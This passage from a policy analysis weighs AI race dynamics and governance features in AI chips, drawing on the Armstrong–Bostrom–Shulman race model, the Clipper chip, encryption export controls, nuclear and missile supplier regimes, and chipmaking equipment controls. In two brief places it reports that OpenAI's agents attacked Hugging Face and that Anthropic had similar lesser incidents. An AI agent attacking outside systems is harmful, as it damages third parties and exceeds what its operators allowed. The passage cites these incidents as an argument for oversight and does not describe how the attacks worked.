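*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a standard mathematical model of the idea that competition makes developers careless. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

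Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will therefore cut safety to win whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The safest choice that keeps the leader in front is

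*s* = Δ/*e*,

or complete safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and the greatest possible enmity, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces it to 40 percent.

Amodei's support for export controls follows similar reasoning. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said he was still concerned about a race and worried about the United States and China being equally matched. In the model, two equal teams with any enmity between them put no effort into safety.

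Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and the American companies are racing one another as well as China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that AI may soon need to slow down, although no company can risk doing so alone. The leading American company is rarely more than a few months ahead of the next, so it has little time for safety work. A law that bound all American developers equally could make the race safer even if it did not bind Chinese developers, because the American companies could slow down without losing ground to one another and use their longer lead over China for safety work.

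In the model, the teams also become more dangerous as they learn more about each other's capabilities, because a leader who discovers that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety. Attestation that revealed only how much computing power each side had could therefore do harm. But the model leaves out binding agreements, which are the main reason for wanting attestation.

Several of its other assumptions fit the American and Chinese case badly. It treats each team's capability as fixed, so a slower leader does not slow the follower, but Chinese developers rely partly on American models. It also assumes that any increase in safety reduces speed, although better security against model theft makes the leader safer and slows its rivals. Finally, it assumes one race with one winner, whereas companies release new models every few months and a country that falls behind can catch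 up again.

The United States and China may not be racing towards the same goal. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes the United States as ahead in large models and software, and China as ahead in physical AI such as robots. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, the United States might not be able to control it either. That weakens the claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of moving fast, though it doesn't show that a Chinese lead would be harmless.

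### Whether restraint by one side helps

Even if China never slows down, American restraint can reduce the total risk, because each country's developers can cause a disaster of their own. Suppose the chance is 10 percent for each country and the two are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent.

If American developers halved their own risk, the total would fall to 14.5 percent without any change in China. The real chances are unknown, but reducing the American risk would lower the total whatever the exact numbers are. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents, so American developers could prevent some accidents without China's help. They are also likely to reach the most dangerous capabilities first while they remain ahead.

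Supporters of the handicap objection can answer that Chinese developers might respond to American restraint by cutting their own safety work if they saw a chance to take the lead. In the example, American restraint would make things worse overall if it raised the Chinese risk from 10 percent to more than about 15 percent. The calculation also leaves out what a Chinese government might do with the most powerful AI, even if that AI worked as intended.

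This answer is strong against a slowdown longer than the American lead but weaker against a delay of two to five months. After a delay that short, American developers would probably still be ahead and would have had more time to find out what their models could do. The delay could still tempt Chinese developers to take more risks, but they already have strong reasons to hurry because they are short of chips and trying to catch up.

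## The Clipper chip and the American encryption export controls of the 1990s

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police decrypt them with a court order. The government also limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could export. American law could not impose either measure on foreign companies. By 2000 the government had dropped the chip and lifted most of the export limits, largely because American companies argued that customers abroad would buy from foreign competitors instead. Opponents of governance features in AI chips cite the episode as a warning. It is a poor guide to how quickly buyers could switch to Chinese chips, because software is far easier to copy than an AI chip. It is more useful for understanding how buyers might come to distrust American chips.

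### How Clipper worked

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a common American cipher. Officials worried that criminals would use the device to avoid wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly drew up an alternative to DES. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to it by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices.

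That alternative was the Clipper chip, which the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented on 16 April as part of a voluntary programme. It encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Its unusual feature was key escrow, which means leaving a copy of a key with a third party. The system worked as follows:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a permanent "unit key". Two government agencies each kept one part of that key.
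2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip also sent a block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its unit key. It then encrypted the whole block with another key that all Clipper chips shared.
4. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call and used the shared key to read the serial number.
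5. They showed the order to both agencies, and each agency released its part of the unit key.
6. The police combined the two parts, unlocked the temporary key and decrypted the conversation.

According to EPIC, a privacy group, the two agencies that held the key parts were the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither could listen in alone, because reconstructing a key took both parts, as Denning (1993) explained in *The Clipper Chip*. But the unit key that unlocked one call would also unlock every other call from the same chip, so the public had to trust officials to decrypt only the calls a court had approved.

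### Why almost nobody bought it

AT&T was the only company to build a full product around Clipper. Under an early plan, the government would buy about 9,000 of the devices for around $1,000 each. The government was the only major customer in the end, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a photograph with notes on the device's history.

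The public disliked the Clipper chip from the start. When NIST asked for comments in 1993, only two of the 320 it received were favourable (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*). In a March 1994 poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. The government let outside experts examine Skipjack, and they found it strong, but many critics were more worried about who would hold the keys. Splitting each key between two agencies did not reassure them, which suggests that dividing the signing key might not make chip licensing acceptable either.

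Clipper was also poor value. By the 1990s companies could often add encryption in software at almost no cost per copy, whereas a programmed Clipper chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. The people police most wanted to listen to had especially little reason to buy one, and Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code for which the government held the keys. In February 1994 the White House (1994) announced that companies could export products containing the chip to most countries, but this did not create a foreign market for them either.

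Later in 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the escrow feature. Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow to Clipper, but the policy continued as "key recovery", in which private companies would hold the keys. Officials promoted it until late 1997. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven former officials, executives, campaigners and experts in 2021 to find out why the government had given up. Most thought the main reason was companies' fear of losing foreign markets. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the biggest factor". Richard George, a former NSA official, disagreed and credited court rulings and public opposition. The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and some had reputations to defend, but McConnell had been well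 placed to know.

The interviews also suggest that officials never properly tested the companies' claim. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when Clipper came out, said that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought a version of Clipper might have been commercially acceptable if, for example, the keys for products sold in Turkey had stayed there under the control of Turkish courts. Clipper is therefore good evidence that a warning about lost sales can defeat a policy, but weaker evidence that the warning was correct. The best support for the warning came from foreign governments. In 1997 the OECD, whose 29 members were mostly rich democracies, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright.

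### The export limits

Until 1996, American law treated encryption as a munition, under the same rules as rocket launchers. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, as EFF, a digital rights group, complained at the time. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows how long a machine testing a billion keys a second, an illustrative speed, would take to try every possible key.

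| Key length | Example from the 1990s | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | American mass-market software for export | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | Skipjack, in the Clipper chip | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | IDEA, a Swiss cipher | About 10²² years |

Many American companies didn't want to make two versions of a product, so they often sold the one with weak encryption at home too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the government took advantage of this by using export rules to influence what Americans could buy.

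The export rules were hard to apply to source code because people could print it. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* included the source code for several ciphers. Anyone could export the book, and a programmer abroad could buy it and type in the code. More than 1,500 copies had sold overseas by 1994. But when an engineer, Phil Karn, asked to export the same code on a floppy disk, the State Department ruled that the disk was a controlled defence article.

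In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered a compromise that let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they committed to developing key recovery. They had to show progress every six months or risk losing their licences. After the two years, anything above 40 bits would again need key recovery. Eleven companies formed an alliance to develop it, which grew to more than 50 members. Their commitment was doubtful. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA was a founding member, wrote in the *New York Times* less than a year later that key recovery was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later said that some members had joined because they didn't want to refuse the government outright.

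The government relaxed its limits on encryption exports in exchange for a promised system that never arrived. It could repeat this mistake with AI chips if it relaxed its limits on sales to a country before the location checks there were working.

In September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove nearly all limits on retail encryption products, whatever the key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000. An update that October allowed immediate exports to the European Union and eight other countries, according to *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000).

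### The evidence on foreign competition

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired a committee of experts in law, intelligence and computer science. In its 1996 report, the committee concluded that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It advised the government to allow exports of DES and to relax the other limits gradually without abolishing them. This position was more moderate than the industry's, and the October compromise partly adopted it by allowing 56-bit exports under certain conditions.

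A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets, but that customers sometimes chose foreign products over American ones that seemed weaker because they couldn't check how strong either was. This second finding deserves more weight than the same claim from a software company, because it was awkward for the agencies that enforced the export limits.

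The best-known count of foreign encryption products came from George Washington University. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) identified 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Of these, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany. The researchers started from an existing database, asked for information on mailing lists and newsgroups, and found most of the new products by searching the web. They judged the average foreign product about as good as the average American one.

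The survey shows that foreign encryption existed, but not how many people used it. It counted a free program with a few hundred users the same as a major bank's security system. Only 167 of the products, about a fifth, used ciphers that the survey classed as strong. Some of the increase may also reflect better searching. The 1997 version of the database contained 963 American products, still about 59 percent of all known products after years of export limits. Americans for Computer Privacy helped pay for the 1999 survey. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, this coalition of over 100 businesses and associations, including Microsoft and Intel, opposed the government's policy.

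Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, was a clearer sign of lost business. It sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, and within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most 10 percent of its revenue. Advisers to the Commerce Department, who described the case in 1998, worried that American companies would lose sales of related products as well as encryption. This part of the warning applies to chips. A customer who buys Huawei's Ascend chips to avoid an American feature will probably also buy Huawei's servers and networking, and its engineers will learn Huawei's software.

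Estimates of the total cost were much less solid. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, put it at $35 billion or more over five years, according to *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998). *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) reported the institute's upper figure as $96 billion, or $140 billion including a key escrow system. Without escrow, the range is $7 billion to $19 billion a year. The estimate's main author described it as the first systematic one from outside the high-tech industry.

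Lost sales can overstate the cost to the country, because the people and money behind them can usually be put to other uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the economic loss is usually a fraction of the lost sales, and cites a range of $500 million to $14 billion for American export controls in general. The institute's upper estimate for encryption alone is above the top of that range. Any forecast of the foreign sales Nvidia would lose because of location checks needs the same discount before anyone treats it as a cost to the United States.

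### Whether buyers can switch as easily

Like Nvidia, CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* treats Clipper as a warning against building controls into chips. It argues that the more people associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors have to offer "trusted alternatives".

For encryption, those alternatives were already on sale. Froomkin (1996), in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, warned that American products built to allow wiretapping could lose sales if buyers abroad could get comparable local products without that feature. Export lawyers call this foreign availability. Under American regulations, it exists when a non-American supplier can provide a product of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

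By 1999 strong encryption passed that test easily. The foreign products were about as good, and once someone has written a program, it can be copied effectively without limit. A customer who rejected an American program could switch to a Swiss one within a day. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, note that people all over the world can buy encryption products or download them free.

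Foreign AI chips aren't yet available in sufficient quantity, because copying a design doesn't produce a chip and Huawei can't yet meet demand even in China. It therefore makes sense that the Chip Security Act's waiver clause depends on a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips. Officials applying that standard in 2028 will need estimates of Chinese memory output, whereas in 1999 they could have confirmed that foreign encryption software was available by downloading it.

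However, the encryption controls lasted longer than one would expect if the availability of encryption abroad had been decisive. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free American encryption program, spread around the world soon after its release in 1991. But it was so hard to use that few people used it, and former officials told Jarvis and Martin that it had hardly affected policy. The NSA worried much more about encryption in products from large companies. Most people used whatever encryption came with their software, which was usually American, so the export limits probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years even though free substitutes existed.

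This is encouraging for supporters of one-sided chip rules. Nvidia's chips are at least as dominant as American software was then, and buyers have far fewer alternatives. The Commerce Department argued similarly in the late 1990s that the controls could work because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, and it noted that most foreign producers were in friendly countries. But friendly governments then refused to adopt key recovery, and the main foreign producer of AI chips is in China, where Washington has even less influence.

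### What the features reveal, and who has to accept them

Clipper would have let officials listen to private conversations, and anyone who stole the escrowed keys could have listened to calls from every Clipper telephone. A location check shows only roughly where a chip is, so someone who stole a list of chip locations would learn mainly which countries had bought Nvidia chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* therefore denies that the Act would create a back door, and says the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. The clause it cites only bars interpreting the Act as requiring such features. A company could still add them voluntarily, and a later Congress could still require them.

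Attestation and licensing are closer to Clipper, because attestation can reveal what a company is computing and licensing depends on a central signing key. One criticism of Clipper also applies to licensing, which is that the system would be only as safe as the office that holds the key.

Clipper's opponents also feared, with some reason, that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. A classified FBI report in 1992 had argued for banning encryption that the police could not read, and in 1993 the White House would not rule out legal restrictions on other products. Buyers of AI chips can point to Bill Foster's planned bill on licence checks as grounds for a similar fear. A location check may be harmless in itself, but a buyer choosing chips that a data centre will use for the next five years will also think about what Congress might add.

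Governing AI chips would burden far fewer people than Clipper would have. Anyone with a telephone could see what Clipper meant for them, and one petition against it collected over 50,000 signatures. Few voters will ever own an AI chip, and five American companies hold most of the world's computing power. But most of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees did not think public opinion had defeated key escrow. Microsoft led the lobbying, much of it through trade associations, and Nvidia has at least as much to lose. William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls at the time, recalled that everyone understood the plan would fail if companies didn't want to make it work. Nvidia has already built Fleet Intelligence, so it has been more cooperative in practice than in its public arguments.

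A compulsory location check would also be much harder for a smuggler to avoid than Clipper would have been for a criminal. The criminal could buy a different telephone device or use free encryption software. A smuggler who wants Nvidia's computing power has to obtain Nvidia chips, and even a chip that stops reporting can expose him. For catching smugglers, this difference matters more than any similarity between Clipper and a location check.

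### How distrust spreads

The argument about key recovery damaged the reputation of American products that had no such feature. The Commerce Department's advisers reported in 1998 that foreign governments and local security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door. The advisers thought some might have misrepresented the policy deliberately. Foreign companies also cited the export controls in their advertising to suggest that American products might be weak or require a lot of paperwork.

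The dispute over Nvidia's H20 followed the same pattern, since Beijing used American tracking proposals to cast suspicion on a chip that was already on the market. Huawei's salespeople could use the same argument in Egypt or Malaysia, even if the American chips on offer had no governance feature. This parallel with the 1990s should worry supporters of chip rules most, because a carefully limited law would not prevent such suspicion.

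Foreign customers now have better reasons for suspicion than they did in 1993. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption systems. According to the *New York Times*, the documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a flaw in an international standard. A foreign buyer who remembers this may not believe an American promise that a chip only reports its location.

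Openness could reduce the problem. The NSA kept Skipjack secret until 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper, so the public had to rely on a small panel's opinion of the algorithm. The code for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is already open, though customers still have to trust the hardware underneath. A location check can use published methods, since only the key in each chip has to stay secret. Commerce could also invite researchers from buyer countries to test the system before requiring it.

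### Weaknesses that outlasted the rules

According to Project DISCO, a technology policy site, software companies responded to the 1990s limits by creating weaker "export-grade" encryption for countries where they could not sell the strong kind. In 2015, fifteen years after the limits ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted it. Their FREAK and Logjam attacks let someone who could intercept a supposedly secure connection trick the browser and the website into using an export-grade key, break the key, and then read or alter the traffic. Americans were exposed too, because the software they shared with the rest of the world still included the weak option.

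A licensing feature in chip firmware could leave a similar problem behind. If Congress repealed the requirement in 2032, chips made before then would still contain the code that shuts them off, and attackers could still look for ways to trigger it. Owners might never install an update that removed the code, just as many websites had never turned off export-grade encryption. An abandoned location check would be much less dangerous, since it could not stop the chip.

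## Supplier regimes for nuclear, missile and chipmaking technology that began small

While European governments were refusing to adopt American key recovery in the 1990s, they were working with the United States to tighten nuclear export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The NSG began with seven governments in 1975 and now has 48, including China. It is the best evidence that a small group of suppliers can grow to include a rival. But its founders already included the Soviet Union, so it was never one-sided in the way that American chip rules are. It also restricts what its members sell to others, whereas governance features change the supplier's own product.

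### How the first seven came together

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. Canada had sold it the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Safeguards are the inspections and record checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out to see whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

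Some exporters had already agreed in the Zangger Committee on a list of equipment they would sell only under safeguards. The committee interprets the export rules in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and did not belong to the committee. American officials warned in March 1974 that other exporters might ignore the list if they thought France would sell the same equipment without safeguards. Huawei poses a similar problem for chip rules today, although France, unlike China, was an American ally.

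Kissinger chose a quiet meeting of the main suppliers over a large public conference. Washington invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. France mattered most, because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without it. French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" and being pressed by the others to accept policies they opposed. They agreed to take part after Kissinger promised the group would decide by consensus.

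The Soviet Union had less to lose from common rules. It had co-sponsored the NPT and already followed similar rules in its own nuclear dealings. It was also not yet a major exporter, so it would lose few sales.

The group was small but included the principal suppliers of the time. By about the end of 1975, its seven members had agreed on guidelines. A buyer had to promise not to use its imports in nuclear explosives, to protect them from theft, to accept IAEA safeguards on them and to get permission before passing them on. Exporters would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for bombs. Eight more governments joined over the next two years, and the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978 on behalf of all fifteen.

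### Thirteen years without a meeting

The members could not agree whether a buyer had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors or only those that used imports. The stricter condition, known as full-scope safeguards, makes it harder to run a weapons programme alongside inspected reactors. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted it, but France refused, and the others could not overrule France because the members had promised to act by consensus.

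The full Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993), who attended meetings in the 1970s and chaired the group in 1992, mainly blames some suppliers' commercial interests. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses newly released British archives and puts more weight on French objections to the NPT and a change of priorities under President Carter. Stewart has better evidence for why the meetings stopped, but the two explanations are compatible, since refusing the condition also let an exporter keep customers who would not accept it.

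The break caused practical problems. By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be buying inverters, electrical devices that can drive the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Inverters also have many ordinary industrial uses, including in lifts. The NSG's list covered only equipment made specially for nuclear work, so it left out such dual-use goods. Britain decided in 1978 to control inverters itself and then approached other governments separately, starting with five countries that it believed made them and then six that might be able to. Britain could stop its own manufacturers, but Pakistan needed only one willing seller elsewhere. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

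Full-scope safeguards spread during the same period as countries adopted them individually. Canada made them a condition of its exports in 1976. Australia and Sweden followed in 1977, then the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978, Japan in 1989 and Germany in 1990. The whole group adopted them in 1992. Stewart thinks agreement was relatively easy by then because most members already had some version of the rule. This is the closest the NSG's history comes to supporting the hope that other countries will copy an American chip rule. However, group-wide adoption took 16 years, and until then a buyer that disliked Canada's terms could try an exporter with weaker conditions.

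### Iraq and the years of growth

After the 1991 Gulf War, governments learned how large Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had been. Much of its equipment was dual-use, and many NSG members had supplied materials and technology for it. The discovery gave them a reason to act together, and the end of the Cold War made cooperation easier. France also decided in 1991 to join the NPT, which removed the main obstacle to full-scope safeguards.

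In April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted both full-scope safeguards and common dual-use controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) described the dual-use agreement as the most important export control initiative of recent years. The agreement covered about 65 items by Strulak's count, or 67 categories according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

The table shows how many governments took part at different dates. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists its founders under 1974, the year Kissinger began the project, but they first met in 1975.

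| Date | Governments | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 7 | First meetings in London |
| February 1978 | 15 | Eight European governments had joined |
| March 1991 | 26 | Twelve more had joined; East Germany no longer existed |
| April 1992 | 27 | Austria had joined |
| End of 2003 | 40 | Twelve more had joined, including Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea; Czechoslovakia had split |
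| End of 2004 | 44 | China, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta joined |
| Since 2013 | 48 | Serbia was the latest to join |

Twelve governments joined between 1978 and 1991, nearly all of them while the full group was not meeting. A long membership list is therefore weak evidence that a regime works. When Britain tried to stop the inverters, it had formal allies in the group but no meeting at which to ask for their help.

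The common list helped the group grow because a government could adopt the rules before becoming a member, just by writing to the IAEA and promising to follow them. Argentina did this in December 1992, attended the next meeting as an observer and became a full participant in 1994. The group also pursued new exporters, and its successive Dutch, Polish and Swiss chairs led talks with governments outside it.

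Members share information about exports they have refused. If one government turns down a dual-use sale, the others are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) also says that common rules create a "level playing field". The group has an interest in saying so, but its reasoning is sound, because an exporter does not lose a contract by insisting on safeguards if its competitors insist on them too.

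The United States pushed for much of this. Kissinger's advisers pointed out that it had some leverage because it supplied France with highly enriched uranium. The Carter administration also pressed France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, and France did. Despite this pressure, France accepted full-scope safeguards only when its own policy changed more than ten years later.

### What China's membership changed

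China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, 29 years after the group's first meeting. Strulak had predicted in 1993 that China would take longer to join than the other new suppliers, though he was encouraged that it had joined the NPT and was willing to talk to the group.

China continued its nuclear trade with Pakistan after joining the group, although Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards. China argued that agreements made before it joined allowed it to keep supplying reactors there, and later agreed to build more. The United States disputed that the old agreements covered the new reactors. The group could do little, because its guidelines are not legally binding, each member decides on its own exports, and the 1992 rule allowed members to honour existing contracts. Russia had already raised similar concerns in 1994 by supplying India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power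 plant.

The United States then sought an exception of its own, and in 2008 it persuaded the group to allow nuclear exports to India, the country whose test had led to the group's creation. India had nuclear weapons and had not signed the NPT. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) shows that members could sell India listed equipment for civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. India did not have to open its military facilities. The National Security Archive says the exemption still haunts efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

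India has since tried to join, but China has kept it out, according to ThePrint's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. China can do this because the group still decides by consensus. A chip regime that admitted China and also decided by consensus would let China block any later tightening of the controls.

### The missile and chemical weapons regimes

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a closer parallel to one-sided chip rules, because its founders left out both the Soviet Union and China. The United States and its six G7 allies set it up in 1987. Its strictest rules cover missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It now has 35 members, including Russia since 1995 and India since 2016. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* counts 34, probably because it predates India's entry.

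China was not a member, but the United States got it to promise to follow the guidelines. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile technology for Pakistan, then lifted them the next year after China promised to observe the original guidelines. It imposed new sanctions in 1993 over further transfers and lifted those after another Chinese promise in 1994. The threat of losing American technology could get China to make promises, but the regime had no inspectors to check whether Chinese companies complied. China applied to join in 2004, but the members never admitted it.

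The Australia Group controls exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Its members discussed emerging technologies at their June 2026 meeting in Paris, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026). Fifteen countries started the group in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons. Like the NSG, it developed after a shock to which members' own companies had contributed as suppliers. It has since grown to 42 countries and the European Union, but China remains outside. Both regimes suggest that allied and middle-sized exporters will join an existing group much more readily than a major rival will.

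### The chipmaking equipment controls

The closest precedent for governing AI chips is the control of the machines that make them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lost sales immediately, while ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still sell many of their machines there.

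Washington spent the following months persuading Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar rules. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese chipmakers therefore had nine to eleven months to buy equipment they expected to lose access to. That delay was still much shorter than the 16 years that full-scope safeguards took. The United States had to coordinate with only two other main governments, both close allies, and companies in the three countries made machines that China could not replace.

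The Dutch and Japanese controls only partly matched the American ones. American companies may not service advanced equipment in restricted Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Washington updated its rules every year until December 2024, then made no further substantive changes while continuing to give its allies time to catch up.

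This gap matters for Huawei, whose chips SMIC makes. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC widely uses immersion scanners from ASML and Nikon in its 7-nanometre production. These machines print fine circuits through a thin layer of water, and China has no domestic equivalent for volume production. Allied companies therefore help maintain SMIC's factories.

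Members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) in April 2026 to close the gap. That month's version would ban sales of immersion scanners to any factory in China. It would also require licences, which officials would normally refuse, to supply other equipment, parts and technical support to SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that covering whole companies is meant to stop them from buying machines for an older factory and moving them to a more advanced one.

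Under the April text, officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories, and allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to the allies' companies, using its authority over foreign goods that rely on American technology. Eastland reports that the version agreed for the defence bill still puts negotiation before American action. That version softens the servicing rule, so ASML would need American permission instead of facing an outright ban. If the president signs the bill in December and the April deadlines survive, the United States could impose controls on allied companies by mid-2027.

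Allied governments strongly oppose the American chip export control bills. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites POLITICO. The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Two of its main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German, so Germany has a direct interest too. Beijing had already denounced the bills in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

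Kissinger offered France a say over every decision, which slowed the NSG down but kept France in it. The MATCH Act instead gives allies a deadline. That could work faster, because ASML depends on American technology and would struggle to ignore American rules. But governments that comply under threat have less reason to look for violations or to help with later rules, such as those for tracking AI chips that pass through their ports.

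The Act's effect on SMIC might also reduce Ascend output less than expected, because Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory rather than dies. Restricting CXMT's memory production could therefore do more to limit the supply of ungoverned chips, without any change to Nvidia's chips.

### Could a chip regime widen in the same way?

A small group of governments could already set the terms for most AI chips sold outside China. American companies design nearly all of these chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the processors and memory. If the United States, Taiwan and South Korea required location checks on exported chips, other countries would have few alternatives as long as Huawei had almost nothing to export. The three governments' position is closer to that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's founders than one might expect from the size of China's chip industry.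 It may not last, because Huawei could have many more chips to sell by 2030.

Other governments also need a specific rule to adopt. The NSG had a detailed public list that a government could write into its own law before joining. American export rules already define which AI chips count as advanced, but no comparable standard exists for checking a chip's location. The Chip Security Act allows the check to use either signals or inventories, which makes compliance easier but leaves Malaysia or South Korea without a single rule to copy. A published technical standard would cost little and would let foreign officials test a location check before requiring it.

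Shocks helped the nuclear regime most when they involved the suppliers' own exports, as India's test and Iraq's weapons programme did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside an American company, so that incident is a better argument for inspecting American developers than for tracking chips abroad. A serious attack that investigators traced to smuggled Nvidia chips would be much closer to the nuclear cases. Governments can't count on such an event, but they can respond faster if they have prepared. In 1992 the NSG could draw on the Zangger Committee's updated list and on safeguards rules that several members had already tried. A working location check could be similarly useful after a shock, even if few countries had already adopted it.

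Joining also has to benefit members, and for a chip buyer the obvious benefit would be easier access to American chips. The United States has not yet offered this to countries such as Malaysia, but it could exempt countries from the November licence rule if they require location checks and share information about diverted chips. Buyers would then have a reason other than American threats to support the checks.

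The United States has less left to offer or withhold when it comes to China. It already blocks China from buying most advanced chips, equipment and memory, so it would probably have to give something back. High-bandwidth memory would be the most valuable concession. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die. At 0.8 H100e each, that would be

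5 million × 0.8 = 4 million H100e,

or about 17 percent of Nvidia's output instead of a little under 4 percent. Washington would be paying China to join a regime by greatly increasing the number of Chinese chips that the regime had to cover. That could be worthwhile if the new chips carried reliable mechanisms, but a bad bargain if China offered only a promise like the ones it made about missiles.

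### Restricting sales and changing the product

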